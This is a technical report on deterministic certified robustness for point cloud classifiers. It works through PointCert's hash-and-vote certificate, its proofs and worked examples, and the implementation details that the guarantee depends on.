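# Deterministic certified robustness for point cloud classifiers under added, deleted and modified points

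## Point clouds, attacks on them, and what a guarantee states

A point cloud is a set of points in three-dimensional space that represents an object or a scene. Each point has three coordinates and sometimes other values, such as colour. Point clouds come from LiDAR scanners, which measure distance with laser light, and from software that recovers depth from pairs of photographs. A point cloud classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a point cloud one label from a fixed list, such as "desk" or "car". Commonly cited uses are autonomous driving and augmented reality.

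Like image classifiers, these classifiers are vulnerable to small changes in their input, and an attacker can change the label by altering a few points. Research on certified robustness seeks to prove limits on such attacks. A certified classifier provides a number for each input, with a proof that altering up to that many points cannot change the label. Earlier certificates had a small chance of being wrong. *PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) removed that chance by using a hash function to sort the points into groups, classifying each group and taking a majority vote.

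### Sets without order or fixed size

The points in a point cloud have no fixed order and their number varies from cloud to cloud, whereas images from the same camera have the same number of pixels, each with a fixed place in a grid. A file can list the same N points in N! different orders, and a network has to give the same output for all of them, as Qi, Su and colleagues (2016) pointed out in *PointNet*. Earlier systems often avoided both problems by converting the cloud into a grid of small cubes, but this used more memory and introduced rounding errors in the shape.

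PointNet passes each raw point separately through the same small network, which turns the point's coordinates into K features. For each feature it keeps the largest value in the cloud, a step known as max pooling, and a final network turns the K maxima into one score per class. The maxima do not depend on the order of the points and can be computed for any number of them. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) argued in *Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* that treating points one at a time loses local shape. Their network, DGCNN, links each point to its nearest neighbours, computes features for every link from the point's position and the neighbour's offset from it, and keeps each feature's maximum over the point's links. The next layer does the same, but its neighbours are the points with the most similar features, which may lie far apart in space. Near the end, DGCNN also applies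 max pooling over the whole cloud. PointNet is the special case in which a link's features do not depend on the neighbour.

At most K points supply the K maxima in max pooling, so a small "critical" subset determines the output. Qi and colleagues proved that the output stays the same as long as the critical points remain and no new point exceeds any of the maxima. They used this to explain why PointNet tolerates missing and stray points. That explanation is fair for random damage, but an attacker can pick out the critical points, and the theorem does not apply once one of them is gone or a new point exceeds a maximum. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) surveys several attacks that target critical points.

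### Four types of attack

*PointGuard* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2021) classifies attacks by what the attacker may do, and Zhang and colleagues kept this scheme. An addition attack inserts new points, a deletion attack removes existing ones, and a modification attack changes the values of existing points, usually their coordinates. A perturbation attack may combine all three operations. Much of the attack literature, however, uses "perturbation" for a small shift of existing points.

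A figure in the supplement to *PointCert* (2023) shows a point cloud of a desk that a classifier labels correctly. After an attacker adds 2 points, modifies 5, or deletes 185, the label becomes "box" or "display". The clouds in those experiments hold around 10,000 points. The counts come from one desk and one attack method per type, so they show how many changes were enough, and a better attack might need fewer. Deletion took many more changes than addition because a new point can go anywhere, including far from the object, whereas deletion can only thin out a surface that thousands of other points still cover.

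In *Explainability-Aware One Point Attack for Point Cloud Neural Networks*, Tan and Kotthaus (2023) fooled popular networks with a high success rate by shifting only one point of the input.

### Perturbation size

A guarantee needs a measure of how much the attacker has changed. Zhang and colleagues, following PointGuard, use the smallest number of added, deleted or modified points that turns the original cloud P into the altered cloud P′:

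d(P, P′) = max(|P|, |P′|) − |P ∩ P′|

Here |P| is the number of points in P, and P ∩ P′ is the set of points that both clouds contain. Changing P into P′ removes |P| − |P ∩ P′| points and introduces |P′| − |P ∩ P′| new ones. Each removed point that can be paired with a new one counts as a single modification, and any unpaired points are deletions or additions. The total number of changes is therefore the larger of the two counts, which gives the formula.

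Take a cloud P of four points: (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1).

| Change to P | Points in P′ | Points in both clouds | d(P, P′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add (2,2,2) | 5 | 4 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Move (1,0,0) to (1.01,0,0), or to (500,0,0) | 4 | 3 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| Delete (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), add (2,2,2) | 3 | 2 | 4 − 2 = 2 |

In the last row, the attacker performs three operations but the distance is 2, because one of the deletions and the addition together count as one modification. As the middle row shows, moving a point counts as one change whether it travels a hundredth of a unit or five hundred units, because the distance depends only on which points are in both sets.

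Because the measure counts changed points and ignores how far they move, a guarantee for 10 changes holds wherever those 10 points land. But an attacker who moves every point of a 10,000-point cloud slightly has made 10,000 changes, which is more than a guarantee of this kind will cover. Zhou, Wang and Chen, in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, make this their main objection to certificates that count points.

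The ℓp norms, standard for images, compare each point with its altered version, so, as Naderi and Bajić note, they require clouds of equal size and cannot describe addition or deletion. The Hausdorff and Chamfer distances compare each point with the nearest point of the other cloud. They work for clouds of unequal size, and attackers often use them to keep a change inconspicuous, but they measure how far apart points are, not how many the attacker added, deleted or modified.

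### Certified perturbation size

S(P, t) denotes the set of all clouds within distance t of P. A classifier g has a certified perturbation size t(P) for the cloud P if g(P′) = g(P) for every P′ in S(P, t(P)). Testing every altered cloud is infeasible because a single added point has about 2⁹⁶ possible positions when coordinates are stored as 32-bit numbers. The argument therefore has to cover all altered clouds at once.

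The definition guarantees that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. A classifier that mistakes a desk for a box can still have a large certified perturbation size for that desk. The guarantee also applies to only one cloud, so the same classifier may withstand 60 changes to one desk and none to another. The label may stay the same under more than t(P) changes, because t(P) is only the largest number of changes the proof covers.

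A certified perturbation size is incorrect if some cloud within that distance receives a different label. Zhang and colleagues call a guarantee deterministic when the computed sizes are always correct, and probabilistic when a size may be incorrect with a stated error probability α. PointGuard's guarantee is probabilistic, although the theorem behind it is exact. PointGuard has a classifier vote on random subsets of the cloud. Computing the exact vote shares would require classifying every subset of k points out of n, so the program estimates them from a sample, and errors in the estimate can make the certified size incorrect.

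For α = 0.001, Zhang and colleagues expect one incorrect guarantee per 1,000 classifications on average, which they consider too many for security-critical systems that classify constantly. At that rate, a system that handles ten clouds a second would issue 36 incorrect guarantees an hour, with nothing to mark which ones they are. An incorrect guarantee does not make the label wrong, however, and causes harm only if an attacker finds one of the altered clouds that it wrongly excluded. The case for deterministic guarantees is strongest where a system makes many classifications and a single failure would do serious harm.

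### Certified accuracy and empirical accuracy

Certified accuracy at t is the share of test clouds that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified perturbation size is at least t. Suppose a test set has four clouds. The classifier labels three correctly, with certified perturbation sizes of 60, 12 and 0, and mislabels the fourth, with a size of 80. The mislabelled cloud does not count at any t, despite its large certified size. Certified accuracy at t = 50 is therefore 25%, since only the cloud with size 60 qualifies. It is 50% at t = 10 and 75% at t = 0, which is the ordinary accuracy without any attack.

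If an attacker changes up to 50 points in each of the four clouds, by any method and with full knowledge of the classifier, the cloud with size 60 keeps its correct label, because the guarantee covers every version the attacker could produce. The other three may or may not be classified correctly. Accuracy is therefore at least 25% under any attack of this size, which is why certified accuracy is a lower bound. If the guarantees are probabilistic, the bound is subject to their chance of error.

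Empirical accuracy at t comes from an experiment. Someone runs a particular attack that changes t points in each test cloud and counts how many clouds still receive the correct label. The quantity of real interest is worst-case accuracy at t, the share of clouds that keep the correct label under every possible change of up to t points. An experiment samples only a few of those changes. If the attack flips a label, the cloud is certainly not safe at t. If the attack fails, a cleverer choice of points might still succeed. So the experiment can overlook vulnerable clouds but cannot invent them, and its result is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy:

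certified accuracy at t ≤ worst-case accuracy at t ≤ empirical accuracy at t

An attack can therefore prove that a classifier is vulnerable but not that it is robust. When Liu and colleagues modified 30 points in each test cloud of ModelNet40, a benchmark of computer-designed objects, the empirical accuracy of plain PointNet was 0%, so its worst-case accuracy at 30 modified points is also 0%. An empirical accuracy of 80% would not have shown whether the classifier was strong or the attack weak. For certified accuracy, low values are the ambiguous ones, because the classifier may be more robust than anyone has managed to prove.

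### How early defences without proofs failed

The first defences for point clouds were supported only by experiments, whose results looked good at first. *DUP-Net* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2018) cleans a cloud before classifying it. It first discards outliers, meaning points whose average distance to their nearest neighbours is unusually large for that cloud, and then a second network fills the surface with new points. On PointNet, it eliminated 83.8% of the point-shifting attacks tested, 50.0% of the point-adding attacks and 9.0% of the attacks that dropped 200 points. Liu, Yu and Su (2019), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers*, concluded that point cloud classifiers were easier to defend than image classifiers.

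That conclusion held only against attackers who ignored the defence. In 2020 Ma and colleagues published the joint gradient attack. As Naderi and Bajić describe in their survey, it searches for shifts that raise the classifier's error on both the altered cloud and the same cloud after outlier removal, so it favours points that the filter does not remove. Liu and colleagues, in motivating PointGuard, cite the attack's high success rates even against DUP-Net. *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification* (2025) reports success rates of about 98% for the attack against outlier removal on both ModelNet40 and ScanObjectNN, a benchmark of scanned real objects.

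*On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks* (Sun, Koenig and colleagues, 2020) reports 100% success against DUP-Net using an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with the defence in mind. It exploits the network that DUP-Net uses to fill in new points. Because that network is differentiable, the attacker can treat it and the classifier as one network and compute which shifts do the most damage.

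Zhang and colleagues cite this 100% as a result against "adversarial training based defenses", which is misleading. Adversarial training means training a classifier on attacked clouds, and DUP-Net does not do this. Sun and colleagues studied adversarial training separately and found it more robust, with a robust accuracy of up to 47.0%, so these results do not show that every defence without a proof fails completely. But 47.0% is an empirical accuracy, which gives only an upper bound on the classifier's worst-case accuracy and does not guarantee a minimum.

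Researchers still propose such defences. *Beyond Defenses* (2026) tests a new training method against a fixed list of attacks, including one that adds 100 points by gradient ascent. It reports results for each attack with and without outlier removal. Adding a stronger attack to the list could lower the lowest reported accuracy but not raise it.

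## The proof for hashing points into groups and voting

PointCert's guarantee comes from counting votes, so a better attack cannot break it. Zhang and colleagues split the cloud into many small groups so that one changed point can alter only one or two of them. An ordinary point cloud classifier f, called the base classifier, labels each group, and the most common label wins. To change the answer, an attacker has to overturn that label's lead, and the size of the lead determines how many changed points the certificate covers. The proof doesn't depend on how f works, so f can be PointNet, DGCNN or any other classifier that always gives the same label to the same set of points.

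### From a point to a group

The program writes a point's values as text and joins them into one string. A hash function turns the string into a large whole number. The program divides that number by m, the number of groups, and the remainder is the point's group number. Points with the same remainder form a sub-cloud. Zhang and colleagues use the hash function MD5 and set m = 400 by default, so a cloud of 10,000 points gives sub-clouds of about 25 points.

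MD5 is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a simpler hash that converts the string to a number, with m = 4 groups. The cloud from the earlier example has the points (0,0,0), (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1), whose strings give the numbers 0, 100, 10 and 1. The remainders after division by 4 are 0, 0, 2 and 1, so group 0 has two points, groups 1 and 2 have one each, and group 3 is empty.

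| Change to the cloud | Groups whose contents change |
|---|---|
| Add (2,2,2), number 222 | Group 2 |
| Delete (0,0,1) | Group 1, now empty |
| Move (1,0,0) to (3,0,0), number 300 | Group 0 |
| Move (1,0,0) to (1,0,1), number 101 | Groups 0 and 1 |

An added or deleted point changes one group. A modified point changes the group it leaves and the group it joins, which may be the same. Zhang and colleagues define the impact factor, τ, as the largest number of groups that one changed point can affect. It is 1 for additions and deletions and 2 for modifications.

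These small values of τ depend on each point belonging to exactly one group. PointGuard's random subsets overlap, and in the worst case a single added point enters all of them. When Zhang and colleagues made PointGuard deterministic by fixing the seed of its random number generator, its certified accuracy was low because one point could still affect many votes.

A point's group must also depend only on the point's own values. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) sets this condition for a defence that splits a training set in the same way. Under it, changing some items, reordering the set or altering its size cannot move any other item to a new group. If a program instead sorted the points and dealt them out to the groups in turn, a new point in the middle of the order would push every later point into the next group, and one addition could alter all 400 sub-clouds.

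Zhang and colleagues also want groups of similar size, because f is more likely to mislabel a sub-cloud with very few points, which leaves fewer votes for the right label. The proof is valid for any deterministic hash function, however uneven the groups are. They chose MD5 because its outputs are spread almost evenly. If it behaves like a random assignment, the sizes of the 400 groups have a standard deviation of about 5 around their mean of 25, so most groups have between 15 and 35 points.

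A cryptographic hash also sends neighbouring points to unrelated groups, so each sub-cloud is a sparse sample of the whole object. Cutting space into boxes would instead give f a desk leg in one group and a corner of the desktop in another. However, even a tiny shift usually moves a point to a different group, so a modification counts as a deletion plus an addition.

### Votes and ties

The base classifier f labels every non-empty sub-cloud. M_l(P) is the number of sub-clouds of P that f labels l, and the ensemble classifier h outputs the label with the largest count. Empty sub-clouds do not vote because f has nothing to classify. They almost never occur with 10,000 points and 400 groups, but small clouds can have many.

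If two labels tie for the most votes, h outputs the one that comes earlier in a fixed numbering of the labels. Breaking ties at random would be the usual choice, but then the same cloud could receive different labels on different runs, and no deterministic guarantee could include a tie. With the fixed rule, label y wins exactly when

M_y(P) ≥ M_l(P) + I(y > l) for every other label l

where I(y > l) is 1 if l has the smaller index and 0 otherwise. In other words, y must beat every label with a smaller index by at least one vote but needs only to draw level with the rest.

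The vote gap G is the winner's margin in this inequality:

G = M_y(P) − max over l ≠ y of [M_l(P) + I(y > l)]

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, use the same quantity, including the tie term, for an ensemble in which each member sees a separate share of the input features. The gap is never negative for the winning label y, and when it is 0, a single changed vote could make y lose.

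### From the vote gap to a certificate

Suppose an attacker's changes alter the contents of k sub-clouds. The other m − k contain the same points as before, so f gives them the same labels and their votes stay where they were. At worst, every one of the k altered sub-clouds had voted for y and now votes for the same rival l. Then y loses k votes and l gains k:

M_y(P′) ≥ M_y(P) − k

M_l(P′) ≤ M_l(P) + k

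The label y still wins if its lowest possible count is enough against the highest possible count of every rival, which requires M_y(P) − k ≥ M_l(P) + k + I(y > l) for each l. Moving the k's to one side turns this into

2k ≤ G

An altered sub-cloud may instead keep its vote, switch from y to a label that cannot win, or become empty and stop voting. The inequality still holds in these cases because each lowers the gap by less than 2.

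An attacker who changes t points alters at most τt sub-clouds, so y is safe whenever 2τt ≤ G. The largest whole number that satisfies this is the certified perturbation size:

t(P) = ⌊ ( M_y(P) − max over l ≠ y of [M_l(P) + I(y > l)] ) / (2τ) ⌋

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. Zhang and colleagues set τ = 1 for attacks that only add or only delete points and τ = 2 for attacks that modify points or mix the operations.

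The derivation doesn't depend on where the attacker puts the points or how much the attacker knows, so the hash function can be public. An attacker who uses it to place every new point in a different group achieves the worst case, which the bound already allows for. Placing 84 new points in a single group changes at most one vote.

### A worked example

Suppose m = 400, with 260 sub-clouds voting for the winner, 90 for its strongest rival and 50 for other labels. If the rival has the smaller index, the vote gap is 260 − (90 + 1) = 169. The certificate is then ⌊169/2⌋ = 84 points for additions or deletions and ⌊169/4⌋ = 42 points for modifications.

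| Attack | Sub-clouds altered, at most | Winner's votes, at least | Rival's votes, at most | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 84 additions | 84 | 176 | 174 | Cannot change |
| 85 additions | 85 | 175 | 175 | May change, as the rival wins the tie |
| 42 modifications | 84 | 176 | 174 | Cannot change |
| 43 modifications | 86 | 174 | 176 | May change |

If the rival had the larger index, the gap would be 170 and the certificate for additions would be 85. The certificate for modifications would stay at 42, because 170/4 also rounds down to 42. Levine and Feizi note that in their setting, too, a fixed tie rule can raise the certificate by at most one.

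### The ceiling for 400 groups

The certificate is largest when all 400 sub-clouds agree. If the winner is the label with the smallest index, the gap is 400, which certifies up to 200 additions or deletions, or 100 modifications. For any other winner, which means 39 of the classes in a 40-class benchmark, some label has a smaller index, so the gap is 399 even though that label has no votes, and the maximums drop to 199 and 99.

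These limits hold however accurate the base classifier is. For a 10,000-point cloud, they are 2% of the points for additions and deletions and 1% for modifications. Increasing m raises the limits proportionally, but each sub-cloud then has fewer points, so f classifies fewer sub-clouds correctly.

How far a real cloud falls below the ceiling depends on how many votes are wrong and which labels they go to. Certifying 50 modifications requires a gap of at least 200. If all wrong votes go to one rival, the winner needs about 300 of the 400 votes. If they are spread evenly over 39 other labels, the winner needs about 205, because each rival then gets only about five. A base classifier that makes scattered mistakes on sparse sub-clouds is therefore much less of a problem than one that consistently mistakes them for, say, tables.

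### Mixtures of additions, deletions and modifications

Zhang and colleagues use τ = 2 for every mixture, since any of the changes might be a modification. This is safe but wasteful when most of the changes are additions or deletions. The condition 2k ≤ G gives a finer rule with no extra work. An attacker who makes a additions, d deletions and r modifications alters at most a + d + 2r sub-clouds, so the label cannot change as long as

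2(a + d + 2r) ≤ G

With the gap of 169 from the example, a + d + 2r can be as large as 84. A mixture of 40 additions, 20 deletions and 12 modifications reaches this limit and changes 72 points, whereas the published formula for mixtures certifies at most 42.

Levine and Feizi count this way when they define attack size. They measure the difference between two training sets by the number of items that appear in only one of them, so a modified item counts twice, once for the version removed and once for the version inserted. For point clouds that number is a + d + 2r. The perturbation size d(P, P′) counts a modified point only once, so Zhang and colleagues need the factor τ.

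The difference between the two measures also matters for PointCert's theorem, which is stated for every cloud in S(P, t(P)), the set of all clouds within perturbation size t(P). With τ = 1 that set is too large, because it also contains clouds with modified points. In the example, 84 modifications have perturbation size 84 but can change 168 votes, far more than the gap allows. The certificate of 84 holds only if the attacker just adds points or just deletes them, as the paper's derivation assumes. For arbitrary clouds in S(P, t), the correct certificate is the one with τ = 2.

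### Testing the claim that the bound is tight

Zhang and colleagues also prove that their certificate is tight, meaning that without assumptions about the base classifier nobody can derive a larger one for this ensemble. The proof constructs a case in which t(P) + 1 changes do alter the label:

1. Define a base classifier f′ that gives the sub-clouds of P the same number of votes for each label as f does. The gap and the certificate are then the same as before.
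2. For an addition attack, put one new point into each of t(P) + 1 sub-clouds that voted for y. For a deletion attack, remove one point from each instead. For a modification attack, take a point out of one such sub-cloud and put it into another, and do this t(P) + 1 times with fresh sub-clouds each time.
3. Let f′ label every altered sub-cloud l′, the strongest rival.

The winner now has M_y(P) − τ(t(P) + 1) votes, and the rival has M_l′(P) + τ(t(P) + 1). Since t(P) is G/(2τ) rounded down, t(P) + 1 is larger than G/(2τ), so 2τ(t(P) + 1) is larger than G. The winner therefore loses its lead, and the label changes.

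Step 3 is valid only if f′ does not have to give two labels to the same set of points. This holds because the original sub-clouds share no points, so a sub-cloud with one point added, or with one removed and at least one left, cannot equal any of the originals.

Step 2 assumes that the attacker can find new points that hash to the chosen groups. The theorem is stated for any hash function, but this assumption fails for hash functions that can never put another point in some of those groups. The assumption is harmless with MD5. In the example, the attacker needs new points in 85 of the 260 groups that voted for the winner. If MD5 behaves like a random assignment, the attacker needs to try about 158 random positions on average.

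For deletion attacks, the proof also needs the chosen sub-clouds to have more than one point, but it doesn't state this condition. Removing the only point of a sub-cloud eliminates its vote instead of passing it to the rival, so the gap shrinks by 1 instead of 2. Suppose a cloud has three points in three separate groups and f labels all of them 1. The gap is 3 and the certificate is ⌊3/2⌋ = 1 deletion. But after two deletions, one vote for label 1 remains and no other label has any, so a certificate of 2 would also be correct. The modification attack needs the same condition because it removes a point from half of the sub-clouds it alters.

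This makes no practical difference for the clouds in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. With 10,000 points in 400 random groups, fewer than one cloud in a million would have a group with a single point. It would matter for sparse scans, such as a cloud of 400 points split into 400 groups. More than a third of those groups would have exactly one point, and the formula would understate how many deletions the ensemble can withstand.

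### What a tight bound leaves open

The proof constructs a classifier f′ that changes its label whenever a sub-cloud changes at all. Tightness therefore means that no larger certificate can be derived from the vote counts alone, though an ensemble built on a trained PointNet may still withstand t(P) + 1 changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise call their version of the result tight against a worst-case adversary who can change a member's vote arbitrarily with any change to its input.

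That assumption is more plausible for additions than for deletions. In a sub-cloud of 25 points, one new point far from the object may well dominate the features that a max-pooling network extracts. Removing one of the 25 leaves the other 24 in place, and it seems unlikely that every such removal would change the label.

For deletions, a program can also check whether removing any single point from a sub-cloud changes its vote. This check is an inference from the proof and is not part of PointCert. A sub-cloud of 25 points has only 25 versions with one point missing, so f can label all of them. If none of these labels differs from the original, an attacker needs at least two deletions to change that sub-cloud's vote. Checking a whole cloud takes one extra classification per point, or 10,000 compared with the usual 400. Zhang and colleagues report less than 0.51 seconds per cloud for ordinary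 classification, so at the same rate the check would take up to about 13 seconds.

In the example, suppose the check finds that one deletion can change the vote of 60 of the winner's 260 sub-clouds, but not of the other 200. The attacker needs the fewest deletions by starting with those 60, which takes 60 deletions and reduces the gap from 169 to 49. After that, each deletion lowers the gap by at most 1 on average, because two deletions in one of the other 200 sub-clouds lower it by at most 2, and one deletion in a sub-cloud that voted for a third label lowers it by at most 1. The attacker needs at least another 50 deletions to make the gap negative, 110 in all, so the certificate rises from 84 deletions to 109.

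The certificate for modifications would also improve if every sub-cloud kept its vote after any single deletion. Then r modifications could change the votes only of sub-clouds that gain a point, of which there are at most r, or lose two or more, of which there are at most r/2. At most 1.5r votes could therefore change, instead of 2r. For a gap of 169, the certificate would go from 42 modifications to 56.

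Checking every pair of deletions would strengthen the result further, but a group of 25 points has 300 pairs, which would raise the time per cloud to about two and a half minutes. Qi and colleagues' theorem about critical points in PointNet could avoid some of these checks, since removing a point that supplies none of the K maxima leaves the output unchanged. The saving is probably small, because most of the 25 points are likely to supply at least one maximum when K is large. The theorem also describes the plain max-pooling form of the network, while the full PointNet has alignment networks that a removed point might affect.

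None of this works directly for additions, because a new point has far too many possible positions to try. A proof would have to bound the output of f over all of them, which requires detailed knowledge of the network. The original formula uses only the labels, so a customer can compute it by querying f, without inspecting the network.

*Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* (2022) already makes a calculation of this kind for data poisoning, where the attacker changes training examples. It drops the "unit-cost assumption" that a single change is enough to corrupt a member of the ensemble. Instead, it computes a minimum number of changes for each member and adds up the smallest of these numbers, for as many members as the attacker would have to corrupt. One of its small examples translates into five voters, four of them on the winning side,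 who take 3, 4, 5 and 6 changes to corrupt. The attacker has to turn two of the four, which takes at least 3 + 4 = 7 changes, so 6 changes are safe. Under the unit-cost assumption, only 1 change would be certified as safe. Certificates computed with the per-member minimums are never smaller than those computed under that assumption, and the method also improved certificates for classification.

Changing how the ensemble counts votes can also improve on the bound, since the tightness proof applies only to a simple plurality. In the example, the 50 sub-clouds that voted for other labels contribute nothing to the winner's lead over the rival. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe a run-off that uses such votes. The first round picks the two labels with the most votes. In the second, every member votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, even if it originally preferred another label. To change the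 prediction, an attacker must either push the winner out of the top two in the first round or overturn the second. The prediction is proved to withstand a certain number of changes against each route, and the certificate is the smaller of these two numbers. In their illustration with four members and three labels, the plurality certificate is 0 and the run-off certificate is 1.

Applying the run-off to point clouds is again an inference, though a simple one, because networks such as PointNet output a score for every label. Suppose 40 of the 50 stray sub-clouds score the winner above the rival and 10 do the opposite. The second round then ends 300 to 100, with a gap of 199 after the tie correction. If no third label would come closer to the winner in such a direct comparison, the certificate for additions rises from 84 points to 99, without examining how f responds to altered sub-clouds.

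## What a program must do for the proof to hold

The vote-counting proof depends on two properties of the program. One changed point must alter at most one or two groups, and f must always return the same label for the same sub-cloud. Ordinary code can easily violate both. Zhang and colleagues give some of the necessary precautions, which are that each point goes into exactly one group regardless of its place in the file and that a fixed rule breaks ties. They do not discuss normalisation, duplicate points, number formats or GPU arithmetic. This report infers the requirements for those from the theorem, although published work describes how rounding errors have broken other certificates.

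### Hash first, then normalise

Point cloud networks usually take a centred and scaled cloud as input. The program subtracts the average of all points, then divides by the largest distance from the centre, so the object fits into a ball of radius 1. If it does this before hashing, one point can change every group. For example, the points (0,0,0), (3,0,0) and (0,3,0) have the average (1,1,0). If an attacker adds (397,1,0), the average moves to (100,1,0).

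| Raw point | Centred, before the attack | Centred, after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | (−1,−1,0) | (−100,−1,0) |
| (3,0,0) | (2,−1,0) | (−97,−1,0) |
| (0,3,0) | (−1,2,0) | (−100,2,0) |
| (397,1,0) | absent | (297,0,0) |

The attacker made one change, but the two centred clouds have no point in common, so the distance between them is 4. For a cloud of 10,000 points, the distance could be 10,001. The certificate is still correct for changes to the centred cloud, but it no longer covers changes to the raw one.

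Rescaling makes this gap in the proof exploitable in practice. Suppose the added point lies 1,000 times as far out as the rest of the object. Dividing by the largest distance then shrinks the object to about a thousandth of its size. Nearly all 400 sub-clouds become tiny clumps, so one added point could plausibly change most of the votes.

The safe order is to hash the raw coordinates and then normalise each sub-cloud separately. Normalisation is then part of f, which may be any function of the sub-cloud. A distant point can still distort the scale of its own sub-cloud, but the bound already counts that vote as lost. Zhang and colleagues use the same freedom to put a network that fills in missing points before f and treat the two together as the base classifier. However, 25 points give only a rough estimate of an object's centre and size, so the developer should train f on sub-clouds normalised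 the same way.

Steps such as converting units or discarding every point more than 50 metres from the scanner are safe before hashing because they handle each point separately, using constants fixed in advance. DUP-Net's outlier filter is unsafe before hashing because whether it keeps a point depends on the rest of the cloud.

The published experiments may well have used point clouds that were scaled before hashing. Zhang and colleagues, in a calculation for a rival method, give 2√3 as the largest distance between two points in ModelNet40. That is the diagonal of a cube with sides of length 2, which suggests the coordinates were already scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The certificates would still be correct for an attacker who edits the scaled files, but they would not cover someone who places an object in front of a scanner whose software then scales the cloud.

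### Reducing the cloud to a fixed size

Many classifiers take a fixed number of points, such as 1,024, so programs often reduce larger clouds to that size. If a program samples at random before hashing, even an unchanged cloud can produce different sub-clouds on each run. A fixed seed makes the sample repeatable, but the program still selects points by their position in a list. Adding one point at the top of the list shifts all the others down by one and can change which of them are selected.

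Farthest-point sampling is a common alternative that spreads the sample evenly over the object. It starts from one point and repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already picked. Suppose nine points lie on a line at the whole numbers from 0 to 8. The program keeps five, starting at 0 and taking the smaller number in a tie, so it picks 0, 8, 4, 2 and 6. If an attacker adds a point at 10, the program picks 0, 10, 5, 2 and 7. Adding one point has replaced three of the five points in the sample.

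To simulate real attacks, Zhang and colleagues did not sub-sample the clouds in their main experiments, though they kept at most 10,000 points per cloud in ScanObjectNN. They report that PointCert also outperforms earlier defences when all clouds are sub-sampled. By the theorem, the certificates in that comparison cover only changes made after the sampling.

A program that needs a smaller cloud can remove points from each group after hashing, which leaves the impact factor unchanged. It can also keep only the 1,024 points with the smallest hash values. An added point then displaces at most one other, and a deletion brings in at most one. Every operation therefore alters at most two groups, so τ = 2 is correct even for attacks that only add or only delete points.

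### Turning numbers into text

The program can use any number format in the strings it hashes, as long as each string depends only on its own point. It can also leave out the separators between coordinates. The points (1,11,0) and (11,1,0) then both become "1110" and share a group, but the proof still holds because it allows any hash function.

Converting a whole array to text in one step is risky because NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, prints all entries in a common format. One very large value can turn every 0.5 into 5.0e-01. An attacker could then change every string, and therefore nearly every group, by adding one point.

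The program should also replace −0 with 0 before hashing. Computers store 0 and −0 as separate values that count as equal but print differently. A scan of a desk standing on the plane z = 0 might contain hundreds of points with a coordinate of exactly 0. Switching the signs of those zeros would move most of the points to new groups, but the perturbation size would be 0 because the points still count as equal.

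### Duplicate points

The theorem treats a cloud as a set, so each point occurs once. A file is a list and may repeat a point many times, for instance because a program padded a small cloud. The simplest remedy is to remove duplicates before hashing. A program can also keep them if the perturbation size counts every copy, but all copies of a point have the same hash value and go into the same group. If 3,000 of 10,000 points were identical, one group would hold more than 3,000 points and the others about 17 each. The proof would still hold, but f would have to classify sparser sub-clouds.

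In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) solved this problem for repeated examples in a training set. They numbered the copies of each example and hashed each copy together with its number, which spread the copies over the groups.

The same method works for points. If a point has c copies, their numbers run from 0 to c − 1. Adding a copy adds number c, and deleting any copy removes number c − 1, since the copies are interchangeable. Either way, only one group changes.

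This depends on the copies being identical in every value that f uses. Suppose ten points share their coordinates but differ in colour, and the program numbers them by coordinates alone. If an attacker deletes the first, the other nine get new numbers, so one deletion can alter ten groups.

### Why the hash can be public

The hash function can be public because the bound covers an attacker who uses it to choose the groups. Gao and colleagues likewise allow the attacker to know the learner's random choices, including the key of their hash function.

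Keeping the hash secret would make little difference even in practice. An attacker who added 84 points without knowing the hash would hit about 76 different groups on average, while one who knew it could hit 84. A certificate that relied on this difference would also be probabilistic, because an attacker who didn't know the hash could still hit 84 groups by chance. People can construct different inputs with the same MD5 hash, but this doesn't help the attacker either, because points with the same hash all land in one group.

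The hash has to stay the same from one run to the next. Python's built-in string hash uses a new random key each time a program starts, unless the user turns this off, so a program that relied on it would split the same cloud differently after every restart. A secret key is acceptable if it is constant and doesn't depend on the cloud.

### Giving the same sub-cloud the same label

An attacker who shuffles the lines of a file has changed no points, so the label must stay the same. In exact arithmetic, PointNet's output doesn't depend on the order of the points. DGCNN's output can depend on it if the code chooses between equally near neighbours by their position in the list. Levine and Feizi, who train networks on parts of a data set, sort each part before training to deal with a similar problem. A point cloud program can sort the points in each sub-cloud by their coordinates before passing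 it to f.

The program also has to remove randomness from f. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, must be inactive. Batch normalisation, which rescales features by their mean and spread, must use the mean and spread stored during training. If it computes them from the current batch instead, one altered sub-cloud changes the features of all the others in that batch.

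If f needs random numbers, for example to pick a subset of points, the program must reset the seed for every sub-cloud. If it only sets one seed at the start, a sub-cloud with an extra point may use up an extra random number, and every sub-cloud after it then gets different ones. Levine and Feizi use the number of each part as its seed, and the same method works here with the number of each sub-cloud.

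f must return a label for every sub-cloud an attacker could create. A sub-cloud with a single point has a radius of 0, so dividing by the radius gives no valid number. If the program then stops with an error, the whole cloud gets no label.

### Arithmetic on graphics processors

Even with fixed seeds, rounding can make a program's results differ between runs. A computer rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴, whereas 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. Graphics processors split long sums into parts that they compute in parallel, and the split can depend on how many inputs they process together. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that the result repeats exactly with the same routine, settings and input. But the software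 may choose a different routine for a different batch size.

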